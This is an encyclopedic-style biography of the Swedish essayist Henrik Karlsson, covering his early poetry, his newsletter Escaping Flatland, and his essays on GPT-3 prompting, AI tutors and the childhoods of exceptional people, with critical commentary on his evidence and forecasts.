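# Henrik Karlsson, Swedish essayist and author of the newsletter Escaping Flatland

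## From poetry and programming in Sweden to a newsletter in English, to 2022

Henrik Karlsson (born 1989) is a Swedish essayist who lives on a Danish island in the Baltic Sea. He writes *Escaping Flatland*, a newsletter on Substack, a platform for free and paid newsletters. Most of his essays are about learning, relationships and creative work. People who follow AI are more likely to know him for a smaller group of essays about language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write and answer questions. The earliest of these essays dealt with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. He also posted early work on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where AI is a constant subject. On the newsletter's about page, Karlsson describes himself as a former programmer and, before that, a poet. He is not an AI researcher.

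Nearly all accounts of Karlsson's life before 2021 are his own, from essays and interviews years later. In them he seldom gives place names or exact dates, and he usually tells an episode to make a point about writing.

### Music, poems and readings

In *Differently free*, Karlsson describes a childhood in the Swedish countryside, where his grandfather Nils, a retired road worker, often looked after him. His first public writing was on a Swedish film forum in the early 2000s. In *Pseudonyms lets you practice agency*, he recalls that he and a neighbour invented an adult user with a backstory and argued at length about the ethics of piracy and the camera work in Andrei Tarkovsky's films. He doubts that he would have become a writer without such forums. He began writing music at 15, after a friend died, and in *Henrik Karlsson*, an interview with the podcaster David Perell for How I Write, he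 says that the music turned into poetry and later into essays.

By 2010, Karlsson had moved from a small town on the Baltic coast to a city he calls only "U." in *On mentors* (Karlsson, 2023). He was 21 and worked part-time at a theatre, driving visiting poets around and making their coffee. That autumn the Swedish poet Niklas Mesaros gave a reading. Karlsson walked him to the station and confessed that he wrote poems too, though he had only about four and had not yet written them down. He typed them into a Facebook chat, and Mesaros told him to keep going. The two later spent a day together in Stockholm, skipping the poetry festival Karlsson had come for.

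Karlsson calls what followed an apprenticeship. He brought three to five long poems a week to Mesaros's apartment and read them aloud, watching the older poet's face at each line. He saw how Mesaros collected lines in a small notebook and shuffled them around on the kitchen table. For two years he opened Mesaros's readings, first across Sweden and then, in 2013, along the East Coast of the United States. He says he learned more about putting sentences together in that time than in the previous twenty years.

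Karlsson told Perell about a different turning point from the same period. At 21 or 22 he spent three weeks in a village in the Bolivian mountains among Aymara people with whom he shared no language. He obsessively filled a notebook that someone had made by hand. Until then writing had been half a game to him. Alone, with nobody expecting him to play his usual roles, he found that it was what he needed to do, and he says he never quite fitted back in at home. He doesn't say whether this loneliness mattered more than the company he credits in the other account.

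His description of the readings helps explain why he came to want both. In *First we shape our social graph; then it shapes us*, Karlsson writes that he gave about one hundred recitals. A director at the Royal Dramatic Theatre in Stockholm had taught him how to move an audience, and invitations came steadily. He argues that in ordinary conversation people imagine how a listener will react and adjust their words just before speaking, which a poet reciting fixed stanzas cannot do. Karlsson would reveal his innermost thoughts to a yawning woman, or have to finish a sentence while people were walking out.

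He got better at predicting these reactions, and then he began to write for them. The poems became a way to make the audience laugh and cry, and they began to feel hollow to him because what pleased that audience was not what he wanted to think about. He gave up that audience and, not knowing how to find another, spent "the better part of a decade" isolated.

### Jobs, and a thin publishing record

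He probably did much of his paid work in that decade, but he does not give dates. Newsletterly's *Henrik Karlsson*, which copies his Substack profile, lists his jobs as programmer, factory worker, poet, teacher, lab technician and coordinator at an art gallery. Matter's *Henrik Karlsson*, a short biography on the reading app, has the same list without the gallery job. Neither names an employer, and both probably go back to Karlsson's own wording, so the second does little to confirm the first.

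In *Ethos and imagination*, Karlsson (2024) remembers that while looking for a career he was bored and alienated by every kind of work he could get, including a single day in telemarketing. He now blames most of this on his own lack of imagination, since he could not see what routine work did for other people. He told Perell that from around the age of 25 he mostly put music and programming aside to concentrate on his family and writing.

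It is unclear how much he published in Swedish. He mentions writing short surreal novels in his twenties, but gives no title, publisher or year for them or for his poems. The evidence does not connect him with any particular Swedish book, as author or editor, and his name is so common in Sweden that a catalogue entry under "Henrik Karlsson" would not be enough to identify him. There is more evidence for his years as a performing poet, though it also comes from him.

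### An English newsletter

Around the end of 2020, Karlsson and his wife, Johanna, decided to leave Sweden, where homeschooling is illegal. They renovated a farmhouse on a Danish island. In *Reflections on my first year writing full time*, Karlsson (2025) recalls writing at five in the morning before work, or late at night while the children slept. Johanna does research for the essays and helps edit them. Many grow out of the couple's conversations.

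The newsletter began in mid-2021. Its name comes from Edwin Abbott's 1884 novella *Flatland*, about a square who lives in a two-dimensional world. In the plot as retold in Scientific American's *Everyone’s a Little Bit “Shapist”*, a sphere tries to explain the third dimension to the square, fails, and carries the square off to see it. The square comes home and tries to tell the other polygons, who do not believe it, and ends up in prison. According to a reader's notes on Karlsson published by dsebastien, "escaping Flatland" to him means making contact with people and ideas that enlarge what one can perceive.

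He first published in English on LessWrong and Reddit, which brought him his first hundred or so subscribers. LessWrong also supplied an editor who helped with grammar and checked facts. But he later told Perell that forum readers expected big ideas, and that Johanna could easily poke holes in his. He had to learn to test each claim against real cases, usually three or four per essay, even when they never appeared in the finished text.

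English itself was an obstacle. Karlsson says in *A summary of what I wrote in 2024* that as late as 2022 he used Google Translate for large chunks of the essays. He most missed the freedom of Swedish word order. In Swedish, he explained to Perell, he could write something like "the through the window thrown ball" and move words about until the rhythm was right. In English, the same phrasing looks like a mistake and makes a foreign writer seem incompetent rather than inventive.

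Karlsson had sold other kinds of writing to magazine editors, but they didn't reply to his pitches for essays like those in the newsletter. Grantmakers also turned him down, although he had raised money for other people.

In late 2021, he published an essay on systems thinking and Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born critic of schools and other modern institutions. In *A blog post is a very long and complex search query*, Karlsson says he had never met anyone else who cared about the combination. He woke before sunrise to find that strangers were reading the essay and wanted to talk about it. In a later post, quoted by the aggregator Bored Reading, he says that almost a hundred people read it and that this astonished him; nothing like it had happened in his 15 years of writing.

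Karlsson describes the period up to January 2023, when his readership suddenly grew, as 18 months of obscurity, which is a little too modest. In October 2022 he wrote that a few thousand people had shared his enthusiasm for an essay on learning with GPT-3. But he had no large following of his own, and he studied traffic data and talked to readers to work out how the Illich essay had reached them.

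### A blog post as a search query

Karlsson published his answer, the "search query" essay, on 5 October 2022 as the third part of a series on choosing one's influences. He proposes that a writer can publish a text to find people without knowing who they are, much as people type a query into a search engine to find documents. Readers who share the interest write back with related material, and the others stop reading.

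Karlsson argues that people pay attention to what surprises them, and simple things soon stop being surprising, so a curious person moves on to more complicated ones. Each person does this in a different direction. Anyone who follows an interest far enough reaches a subject that nobody nearby cares about, and the internet speeds this up because there is always more to read. Karlsson describes the result as loneliness, such as visiting one's parents and having to choose between being incomprehensible and talking about nothing much. His remedy assumes that other people are in the same position and that some of them are obsessed with the same thing.

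Karlsson distrusts the usual advice to make writing accessible. He traces it to mass media, where a text has to suit a large and mixed public. A blogger who wants to meet a few particular people is writing for readers who got past the simple version of the subject long ago, and the digressions and obscure references that an editor would cut are what will catch their attention. Karlsson values clear writing, up to a point, but he objects to removing everything that a general reader might not follow. He tells a story about the composer Morton Feldman, who was told to write for the man in the street. Feldman looked out of the window to see who was there and saw the painter Jackson Pollock.

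Karlsson offers a test instead of rules. Writers should ask what would have made them jump off their chair if they had read it six months earlier, then write that in as much detail as they would have wanted. They have no reason to simplify, because their earlier self knew less but was not stupid. Karlsson gives his GPT-3 essay as an example. He made it long, filled it with messy real examples, and wrote it in a more literary style than he thought the average LessWrong reader would reward. The blogger Jim Nielsen (2023) copied the test into a public notebook, under the title of the essay it came from, as an answer to the common question of what to blog about.

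Readers' replies gave Karlsson both company and information. He lists messages about language models, cow breeding, the Roman rhetorician Quintilian, 19th-century dictionaries and graph-based operating systems. Some came from people describing tools they were still building, which he could not have found by searching the public web. When intelligent readers attacked an essay, he invited them to comment on the next drafts. A post need not be long to attract useful contacts. Karlsson points to the blogger Alexey Guzey, who built a useful network with lists made up largely of quotations.

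Karlsson's practical advice rests on a larger claim, that people are shaped both by what they take in and by who receives their work. In the opening essay of the series, he models a person's surroundings as a directed graph, in which one-way links connect the person to sources of input, such as books, friends or a church building, and to those who receive the person's output. (He took the word "milieu" for these surroundings from a conversation with GPT-3.) At his poetry readings, he had let an audience he had not chosen pull his work away from him. A writer who selects readers by writing specifically can put the same pull to good use. In *Writing up*, Karlsson (2023) restated this the following spring as a rule to address the most fascinating people one knows or can imagine, since a writer who talks down to readers will attract readers who are no help. Even a well-chosen audience exerts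 some pull, though, and he admits that he still has to return to solitude sometimes.

An essay that few people will like also has to reach those few. Karlsson compares the internet to a river system, in which messages travel up from small networks to large ones and then down to other small ones. He tested this by tweeting the essay's title when he had about 100 followers. Two somewhat larger accounts shared it. Within an hour or two it had reached its largest accounts, which had 84,000 and 681,000 followers, while smaller accounts took much longer to pick it up. He concludes that writers should send a piece to whoever seems closest to the reader they want. He once sent an essay on online apprenticeships to the blogger José Rincón, who never replied but tweeted it, and a handful of interesting people found Karlsson that way.

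The tweet only weakly supports the idea as a whole. It was a single catchy line, not a long essay on a narrow subject, so it is evidence about how messages spread but hardly about whether precise writing attracts better company. Karlsson relies on the replies he received as evidence for that. His account doesn't include writers who published equally specific essays and heard nothing back, and there may be many of them. His case does show that a writer with few connections could find correspondents on a subject that magazine editors had ignored.

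Karlsson sees forums as a starting point for writers. He likens them to intellectual cafés, where a newcomer can find company immediately and passing strangers may share a piece more widely. He thinks writers outgrow them because a forum is a search query that somebody else wrote. LessWrong, for example, gathered the people whom Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had attracted with their earlier blog posts. By October 2022 he relied on forums less, because an email to his subscribers and a few tweets more precisely reached the readers he wanted.

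## Essays on language models, 2021 to 2023

Karlsson came to language models through his notes and his research on education. In a LessWrong comment, he credited a post there with changing how he took notes. He moved them into Obsidian, a program for linked text files, limited each note to one idea, and titled it with a full statement. He could then cite one note inside another, much as a programmer calls a function. When something he read changed his mind, he rewrote the note's title. The new title appeared in every note that linked to it, so he could later see which arguments no longer held. Four months in, he called the switch the best thing that had happened to him since having his daughter.

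His other early posts on the forum were about online apprenticeships, Swedish popular education and the architect Christopher Alexander's ideas about learning. In this research, he kept running into questions he did not know how to google.

### Turning notes into essays

"Reader-generated essays" grew out of the note system. The essay is undated, but an early comment refers to an OpenAI post on factual accuracy as published that day, which suggests December 2021. Karlsson argues that an essay has two layers, the ideas and the language that expresses them, just as the story of Red Riding Hood is separate from the words of any one retelling. He often found it hard to handle both at once because struggling with the wording hurt his thinking.

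Karlsson thought GPT-3 could handle only the wording. The essayist Gwern had asked it to write Harry Potter in the voice of Hemingway. Line by line, Karlsson found the result more alive than the work of many poets he had once had to read for an anthology, but it was incoherent as a story. He suggested that people supply the ideas and a model write them up.

Karlsson used his own routine to illustrate how a language model could speed up essay writing. He described his notes as a knowledge graph, a collection joined by links, and an essay as a single path through it. He would start from an interesting note, follow links until he reached the end of the argument, and paste what he passed into an outline. The outline had the ideas and sources in the right order, but its bullet points were too dense for an ordinary reader. Making them readable took him five to ten hours, and he wanted to hand this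 part over to a model. The model did not need to be very good. He already ran the Swedish parts of his essays through Google Translate and spent perhaps 20 minutes repairing the result. He estimated that an assistant of similar quality would reduce the time an essay took him by an order of magnitude.

That estimate seems too high, given that in August 2022 he said a good essay takes 20 to 100 hours in total. Saving five to ten hours would cut the time for a 20-hour essay by a quarter to a half, and for a 100-hour essay by a tenth at most. A tenfold gain is plausible only for the writing-up stage.

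Karlsson's sample conversion also casts some doubt on the two layers, outline and prose. He lists notes on the advantages of nested bullet points, then gives the chatty paragraphs he would like a model to make from them. The paragraphs gain jokes about Muggles and goblins but lose the only concrete example in the notes, a supporting argument that ends up under the wrong point. A writer who cared about the ideas would still have to check the prose against the outline.

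Karlsson hoped that making writing easier would release knowledge held by people who write badly or have no time to write. He added in brackets that it would also release "an endless flood of misinformation".

In the second half of the essay, Karlsson imagined a later model, which he called GPT-5, whose prose needed no editing. Readers could then choose their own route through another person's knowledge graph, starting at any note, and the model would write the text as they moved. Clicking on something interesting would turn the essay in that direction. Zooming out would make the model draw on fewer levels of subpoints and write a summary, and zooming in would bring the details back. The notes would stay the same, but the wording would change to suit the reader, who could choose the voice of a dead author. Readers could save their route as a link for a friend to follow or leave. Karlsson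 thought that some people might make a living by finding strange routes through other people's notes.

Gwern replied that repeated prompting and further training could probably expand outlines into books. Years later, another reader commented in Chinese that two websites had fully implemented the kind of exploration Karlsson imagined. Karlsson later proposed a simpler version, quoted in Carrigan's *Feeding thought shrapnel and fragments to LLMs* (2025), in which writers publish dense private notes and readers use a model to fill in the explanations.

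The essay also contains his first published joke about AI and extinction. He predicts that essays that need no editing will arrive "two weeks before the singularity", the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding, and says the AI might then tire of people and decide "to discontinue humanity". He adds that until then he would appreciate it if GPT-3 could write his essays.

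### Prompting as a kind of blogging

In "Using GPT-3 to augment human intelligence", Karlsson (2022) turned from writing to research. He began the essay in March and published it in August. It opens by comparing a blog post to a search query, an idea he expanded that October. Readers' replies saved him weeks of research, but each post took a lot of work to write. Prompting GPT-3 felt uncannily similar to him, because in both cases he wrote a text to provoke a useful response. His readers still gave better responses than the model, though he expected it to improve quickly and become cheaper.

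Karlsson describes a language model as a new interface to the internet. GPT-3 had learned from internet text, and a user can rephrase many questions as the beginning of a text for it to continue. He compares this to programming in Python instead of C, which wastes some computing power but lets the programmer try ideas faster. A user could move between distant subjects at the speed of conversation by asking follow-up questions.

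Karlsson illustrates the drawback with GPT-3's answer to the question of who the first pope was. It named Linus, gave his reign as 67 to 79 AD, and wrote in a short biography that he was born in Rome. According to Wikipedia, Karlsson noted, Linus came from Volterra, died two years earlier and was not the first pope. He points out that a system that predicts words would be expected to choose Rome, the most predictable birthplace for a pope. Such an error is called a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Karlsson put the risk of a hallucination at 55 percent, based on a chart of factual accuracy.

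Karlsson treated prompting GPT-3 as a skill and never relied on a single answer. He first ran a prompt with the "temperature" at zero, which gives the most predictable wording, then raised it to get riskier answers and submitted the same prompt at least five times. He kept the most interesting replies and cut the dull stretches. He tried this on a question from his own research, how to organise online education around apprenticeships. Most of the points were familiar, but he had not seen anyone suggest that feeling isolated might interfere with online learning. He didn't know whether this was true, but thought it worth considering. Because he picked the best of many answers, the test shows what a patient user with background knowledge could get out of GPT-3. A beginner would have had more trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

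Other techniques set the model against itself:

- Users could have it imitate two well-known thinkers and stage a debate. Karlsson's example came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, and he admits that he could not have produced one as good.
- He asked for the best case against his own idea, or against what GPT-3 had just written. If the reply was weak, he edited the conversation so that the model seemed about to argue the opposite, and ran it again.
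- To catch errors, he recommends checking whether repeated runs contradict one another, supplying model answers and asking for reasoning step by step. Newer models could also provide links to research papers.

Karlsson did not always mind errors in GPT-3's output. In one session he had it continue a passage about patents and city size as if it came from the notebooks of Blaise Pascal. GPT-3 produced an argument that new ideas depend more on cities than on companies. Karlsson thought one of its premises was false, because employees at large companies are on average more creative than those at small ones. But he got three new questions from it within minutes and counted that as a success. This standard suits a writer who will spend months checking the subject afterwards, but not someone who needs an answer the same day.

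A LessWrong user called Viliam had warned of "linguistic bubbles", in which a user's choice of words would steer the model towards bad information. Someone who asked about evolution using a phrase creationists favour, such as "irreducible complexity", might get a creationist answer. Karlsson tried the phrase and got a reply from GPT-3 that the argument had no scientific support. He got it to defend creationism only by having it play Pope Linus in the middle of a drug-induced vision of hell. He concluded that such bubbles take effort to create. However, he had tested a famous controversy, for which developers could easily prepare a model, so his result is weaker evidence about obscure subjects.

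Karlsson compared the limits of GPT-3 to the edge of the landscape in an old video game. The model handled general ideas such as qubits or thermodynamics well, but under closer questioning it repeated itself or made things up. To test it on detail, he asked a question about the film *Inception* that Chinchilla, a more capable model from DeepMind, had handled. He first presented GPT-3's answer as an invention, then added a note wondering whether it was right, and a commenter's memory of the film largely supported it. Even a careful user could mistake a correct answer for a hallucination. Karlsson left open whether such limits would eventually disappear in larger models. He thought it would take several years before conversations with language models were worth the trouble for the average user, but by spring 2023 he wrote that models were improving faster than anticipated.

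In *A conversation in which I teach GPT-3 to read a book*, Karlsson (2022) tries to fix one of the model's limits. He tells GPT-3 that it can process only about 3,000 words of conversation and so, unlike his wife, shares no past with him. He then used a program that turns passages into numbers according to their meaning to find the parts of *Inadvertent*, the Norwegian novelist Karl Ove Knausgaard's book on why he writes, that were closest to a question, and pasted them into the conversation. Before this, GPT-3 had invented a story about Knausgaard taking a writing class while working as a janitor. Afterwards it gave vague but correct answers and could quote a relevant passage. Its answers got worse as the conversation went on, until it was making everything up and he had to paste the quotations in again.

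In the same November post, Karlsson noted that search, internet access and the ability to run code would turn models from text-completion tools into agents that act, observe the result and decide what to do next. He called a video of one such system "uncanny" and told readers to expect much more of this. At the end of the August essay, he imagines people walking off the map, led by an "alien intelligence", a phrase he had used earlier in the essay for the readers who answer his posts. He writes, "We don't know what it will do with us out there." These remarks express unease, but he doesn't accompany them with an argument about AI risk or a proposal for addressing it.

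### AI tutors and the prize bull

Karlsson returned to the subject of education in an essay from late March or April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Salman Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, had just demonstrated a GPT-4 tutor that led a student through a maths problem with hints and questions. Karlsson was using the same model to study graph theory. It helped him find the technical terms for his vague intuitions and wrote simulations of social networks, though he used a textbook alongside it. He was sure that it sped up his learning but doubted that it would do the same for most schoolchildren.

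Karlsson argues that schools would waste AI tutors, and he explains why with a story from Bruce Chatwin's *In Patagonia*. In the 1960s, the Chilean government set up a model farm in Punta Arenas. After the farm workers ate its bull, the government bought a prize bull in New Zealand, flew it in and presented it with speeches. The workers ate that one too, within three days. Karlsson thinks the farm lacked a culture that could make use of a bull, and that schools likewise lack a culture that could make use of AI tutors.

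The enthusiasm for tutoring goes back to the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises a median student's score by two standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, that student would outperform about 98 percent of the others. Karlsson writes that the student would be in the top 1 percent, which is slightly too high. He also cites a later meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies and estimated a gain of 0.36 standard deviations. On the same curve, that would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. This is less than a fifth of Bloom's effect, but still a large gain for a single intervention.

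Karlsson was more careful here than some promoters of AI tutors. According to mathchops, in *A Lesson For AI Tutors*, both Khan and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were still citing two standard deviations in 2023. But Karlsson did not dismiss the higher figure altogether, and he quotes the blogger José Luis Ricón's view that very good tutors and very good software can probably reach it.

His argument concerns whether students will want to use a tutor, so it does not depend on which number is right. In what he calls a high-growth culture, people value learning and push one another to become skilled. Karlsson expected children in such cultures to advance quickly with AI, and other children to use it for distraction and to avoid work. In his survey of exceptional childhoods, he had found a great deal of private tutoring, but also adults who took the children seriously and included them in their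 conversations. As a contrast, he describes living in his late teens in a house in Malmö that a street gang controlled. Twelve-year-olds showed him their guns in the laundry room and could not understand why he read books.

Karlsson argued that AI tutors are an economic complement to learning cultures and a substitute for ordinary teaching, so better tutors will make a good culture more valuable and teaching less valuable. He wanted money and effort to move from teaching to building cultures, which he called the main bottleneck in education. He was vaguer about how to build them, pointing to martial arts lineages, online communities and small experimental schools. He offered to write up what he knew if readers were interested, and many were. When one asked whether the post was out, he replied that he had 934 hours of work left.

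### What readers objected to

A reader who worked at a centre for self-directed learning agreed with Karlsson about culture but blamed school itself. The reader said that children who came from school at first rejected anything that looked like formal learning, and only later began to set their own goals. For children who had begun to do so, a language model was a more powerful Google. This account makes Karlsson's argument more specific by suggesting that adding AI tutors to an unchanged school would achieve little.

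Another commenter questioned the line between tutoring and culture, suggesting that part of a tutor's power comes from contact with an adult who is excited about understanding the world and believes the child can understand it too. If so, handing basic tutoring to software would remove one of the ways culture spreads. This is a good objection, and Karlsson's own examples support it, since the tutors in the exceptional childhoods he describes were often parents and relatives.

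When someone hoped that AI tutors could create small cultures of their own and inspire children who would otherwise not care, Karlsson replied that his gut reaction was that they could not. He thought it might be possible if developers learned how to trigger people's instincts for attachment and status, but said something about this vision seemed "spooky" to him.

The most basic objection was that AI already outperformed many people on knowledge tasks, so there might be little point in helping more people become skilled. Karlsson thought it was still worth doing, because he assumed that a life of growing skill is more pleasant than the alternative. He also argued that nobody knew how far AI would advance or how large a part humans would play in solving problems, so it was sensible to have capable people available "in case AI won't".

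### Trials and forecasts

Karlsson also said in the comments that he remembered a randomised trial in which Khan Academy failed to raise test scores in schools. A later commenter brought up the "5 percent problem", citing a favourable report on automated tutoring that based its claim of success on 4.7 percent of participants. If the students who use a program most are also the most motivated, their results are weak evidence of how well it works for the rest. This fits Karlsson's expectation that tutors would mainly help those who already wanted to learn.

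The design of the software also matters, and Karlsson gave this less attention. In the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, Cohen describes a maths study in which students with free use of AI did their assignments faster and more accurately, but their later results fell by 17 percent. A second group, who could ask the AI only for advice, clarification or parallels from other problems, had to work harder and retained more. The first group did what Karlsson had predicted, but changing the tool was enough to improve the outcome without a change in culture.

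Eedi, a British maths-education company, ran a study with Google in which an AI tutor worked alongside normal school lessons. A reader's summary on Eedi's newsletter gives a hallucination rate of 0.14 percent. Human supervisors approved every message before it was sent and changed a quarter of them, mostly on the emotional and personal side of teaching. The reader concluded that this was human tutoring with AI assistance. If so, the study is stronger evidence about what a teacher can do with a model than about a child using one alone. Erik Hoel, who had written about the private tutors of historical geniuses, has also grown less enthusiastic. In *Sticky humans in a post-AGI world*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he lists tutoring among the fields where people's preference for other people will matter.

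In the essay on tutors, Karlsson bet that US PISA scores would rise by less than 5 percent by 2028 if schools introduced AI tutors. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. The latest results, from tests taken in 2025, came out in September 2026. The average US reading score fell by 14 points to 490, K-12 Dive reported, while maths and science scores showed no significant change from 2022. PISA now runs every four years, so there will be no new round before his deadline.

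He has effectively won, but the bet was safe. A 5 percent rise in reading scores would have meant about 25 points. The OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, equates 28 points with about one and a half years of learning, so he was betting against an improvement of more than a year. The US sample was also flawed. The OECD warns that missing schools could have shifted the results by up to about 15 percent of a standard deviation, or roughly 15 points, and missing students by about as much again. Neither shift alone would have been enough to produce the rise he bet against.

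The result is poor evidence for his theory about culture. He did not specify how many schools had to adopt AI tutors for the bet to count. Average reading and maths scores across the OECD also reached record lows in the same round. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that nobody has a definitive explanation, though possible causes include absenteeism, classroom disruption and phones. Tutors could have helped a little while something else lowered the scores.

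Karlsson also made a more personal forecast in a footnote to the 2022 essay on GPT-3, predicting that by 2025 he would prefer the AI to a trained doctor in most cases. Only he can say whether that came true, and he does not seem to have returned to it in public. Progress in medicine offers little help in judging it. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol considers more accurate reading of medical images to be AI's most significant contribution so far. That helps doctors do their work, whereas Karlsson predicted he would usually choose the AI over them.

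## Finding readers and an income, 2023 to 2024

When Karlsson wrote about AI tutors in spring 2023, his newsletter was already growing quickly because of "Looking for Alice", an essay on finding a partner. In a review of the year, Karlsson (2023) explains that he wrote it in December 2022 for two friends who had asked what he thought about the subject. He considered it too private to publish, but friends passed it around, someone posted it on Twitter, and he decided to put it on the newsletter himself.

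This almost certainly caused the jump in readers in January 2023. By May, when the newsletter turned two, it had 42 times as many readers as a year earlier. Karlsson does not give the underlying numbers, and the starting point was probably low.

Karlsson published 37 essays that year. He told a reader that he had published about eight in 2022. He wrote on 351 days of the year, following a plan he had made at 26. Sad that he wrote badly, he had decided to write every day for 25 years before worrying about whether the results were any good.

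"Dostoevsky as lover", about having deep conversations, was one of his five most popular essays of the year. Another essay, on the workbooks of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck and the filmmaker Ingmar Bergman, was the first he wrote with Johanna. It reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. He also published predictions about AI for the next ten years, including that systems could do doctoral-level mathematical research by about 2030. He felt that every essay he wrote on another subject ended with the unstated question of whether it would still make sense as AI improved.

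### "Looking for Alice"

The title comes from a story about the writer Gertrude Stein, who was asked if she was a lesbian and answered that she just liked Alice. Karlsson told How I Write that this was a throwaway line in the middle of the draft. He moved it to the top once he had finished the essay and could see what it was about. He now writes most openings last, because his early attempts come out pretentious.

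In passages that readers copied into the comments, Karlsson recommends going straight to the strange parts of oneself instead of talking safely in a café, so that two people quickly find out whether they fit. Keeping a blog helps because it puts off those who would not fit anyway, which applies his idea of the blog post as a search query to love. One reader picked out three ideals: being able to talk for 20,000 hours, being comfortable discussing painful decisions, and having conversations that keep producing new ideas. Karlsson replied that conversation is a skill, and that he and Johanna had started with about two of the three.

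He had felt very awkward about publishing the essay, but several readers said they liked its openness. People who recruit staff also wrote to say he had described their job. These replies come from people who enjoyed the essay, so they are limited evidence of why it spread. The subject must have helped, since far more people want to find a partner than want to read about Ivan Illich and systems thinking. Karlsson had argued that writing for a few particular people attracts a small, well-matched audience, but this essay, which he wrote for two people, reached a very large one.

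Karlsson has not withdrawn the advice, but looking back on 2024, he says his relationship essays of the previous year were about how other people help us grow and discover ourselves. This had come to seem too instrumental to him, as if a partner were a means to self-improvement. In two newer essays, "On feeling connected" and "Self-help for cocoons", he wrote more about generosity and treated relationships as valuable in themselves.

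In early replies to readers, he had already qualified the advice about speed. When one reader pointed out how much depends on timing, he agreed that he had been extremely lucky. He mentioned a friend who waited five years for the woman he later married, and a couple who ate dinner together every week for 25 years before admitting they loved each other.

### The childhoods of exceptional people

One of Karlsson's 2023 essays on education came out of helping Erik Hoel search the literature on how historical geniuses grew up. His first impression, quoted on the blog Isegoria, was that the teaching methods differed radically but the children all spent their days around highly competent people.

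Karlsson, in *Childhoods of exceptional people*, began with twenty names that a random Swede might recall and associate with genius, such as Leo Tolstoy, Marie Curie and John von Neumann. He read biographies of them and took notes. He then tried to think of exceptional people who did not fit the patterns he was seeing, and ordered books about them too. In the end he had skimmed 42 biographies. He gives rough shares for each pattern:

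| Pattern | Karlsson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Grew up in an exceptional social setting | More than 95 percent |
| Had time to roam and directed much of their own learning | About 95 percent |
| Learned at home, most often until about age 12 | At least two-thirds |
| Had a tutor for more than an hour a day | About 70 percent |
| Became an apprentice to someone at some point | About 90 percent |
| Did so before turning 14 | About 30 percent |

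He admits he was "basically making these numbers up" for tutoring, and calls the result an informed guess. The table's figures are therefore less precise than they look.

In the cases Karlsson describes, adults expected the children to understand difficult things and let them take part in real work. Von Neumann joined discussions about running his father's bank before school age. When the five-year-old Bertrand Russell refused to believe that the earth was round, his grandparents called in the vicar to reason with him. But the children also had a lot of empty time. Karlsson guesses that they spent one to four hours a day on formal study, and he thinks the interests that later made them famous often grew out of boredom.

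Karlsson's most detailed example is John Stuart Mill, who walked with his father, James, every morning and told him what he had read the day before. When John Stuart was 13, James began explaining political economy on these walks, one part a day. The boy wrote a summary for the next day, and his father made him rewrite it until it was clear. James then turned the notes into a book, published in the year John Stuart turned 15. Karlsson calls this a cognitive apprenticeship. Thinking can't be watched the way carpentry can, so a thinker has to talk or write before anyone can imitate or correct the thinking.

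The scientist Michael Faraday is harder to fit into the first pattern in the table. He grew up poor and had less than a year of school. Karlsson includes him among those with exceptional surroundings, arguing that he created them himself, first through the books at the bindery where he worked and then by winning over the chemist Humphry Davy. Counting surroundings that people created themselves makes the pattern nearly impossible to contradict, because almost anyone who becomes a great scientist will eventually have met other scientists.

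### What a sample of successes cannot show

One reader objected that the essay looked only at people who had succeeded. The reader said that many people who failed had done the same things, and thought that being gifted explained the results. Karlsson had already conceded part of this. Von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six, and Karlsson saw no way to get his own five-year-old, whom he was tutoring, to that level within a year. He thought Hoel put too much weight on tutoring and too little on talent, though he suspected that Mill's skill came mostly from education.

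Even an accurate figure of 70 percent would not show that tutoring helps. Karlsson would also have to know how many similar children had tutors and never became famous, and the biographies don't include those children. Asked about class on LessWrong, where *Childhoods of exceptional people* also appeared, he said that nearly everyone in the sample probably came from the richest tenth of the population. Most had grown up in the 1800s. If 70 percent of other rich children at that time also had tutors, the figure would not help explain what made the children in the sample exceptional.

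The same gap makes it harder to judge whether such an upbringing does harm. A commenter worried that it might produce a few more geniuses and many more miserable people. Karlsson replied that he would never do some of the things in the essay himself, but that only Russell and Woolf stood out as very unhappy, though Mill also suffered from being pushed too hard. Another reader pointed out that children damaged by the same treatment would seldom have become famous enough to be in the sample. The writer Ian Leslie also warned of a trade-off between brilliance and happiness, according to *How to raise a happy genius*, which describes the debate that followed the essay.

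Researchers who study top performers have tried to improve on this by adding a comparison group. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) compared world-class performers in fields such as science, sport and music with people just below that level, and found that the very best had practised a wider range of disciplines. This is consistent with Karlsson's point about free exploration, but the study did not test tutoring.

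Comparing the excellent with the very good also leaves out everyone who dropped away earlier. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection bias in expertise research, argues that this filtering could distort much of what people believe about how expertise develops. The distortion can go in either direction. For example, if either great talent or a remarkable education can make someone famous, then famous people with an ordinary education will tend to be the most talented, and education will look less useful among the famous than it was.

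Karlsson's essay is most useful as a source of ideas for parents to try. He recommends taking children seriously and including them in adult conversation, which takes little effort and is unlikely to hurt them, even if none of them becomes as exceptional as John von Neumann.

### Cultures beyond the family

Few families can invite guests like Henry James to dinner, as Virginia Woolf's father did, so Karlsson also looked for institutions that could give more children something similar. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *It was not an education system* (2022), he recalls an example from his childhood: four open learning facilities within five minutes' walk of his home on the Swedish coast. He and his friends renovated one of them, an abandoned church, with money from a study association and used it as a recording studio. In another, a man from Montpellier taught him French.

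Karlsson uses these places to explain Swedish pop music. He asked why Sweden does so well in music in *Scene creation engines and apprenticeships* (Karlsson, 2022) and returned to the question in 2023. In some years, he writes, a country of 10 million people has supplied a quarter of the top ten hits in the United States. He credits the ease of starting a band in Sweden and the experienced producers who find talented teenagers early and train them. The explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the biographies, because he does not look at countries with similar facilities and few hits.

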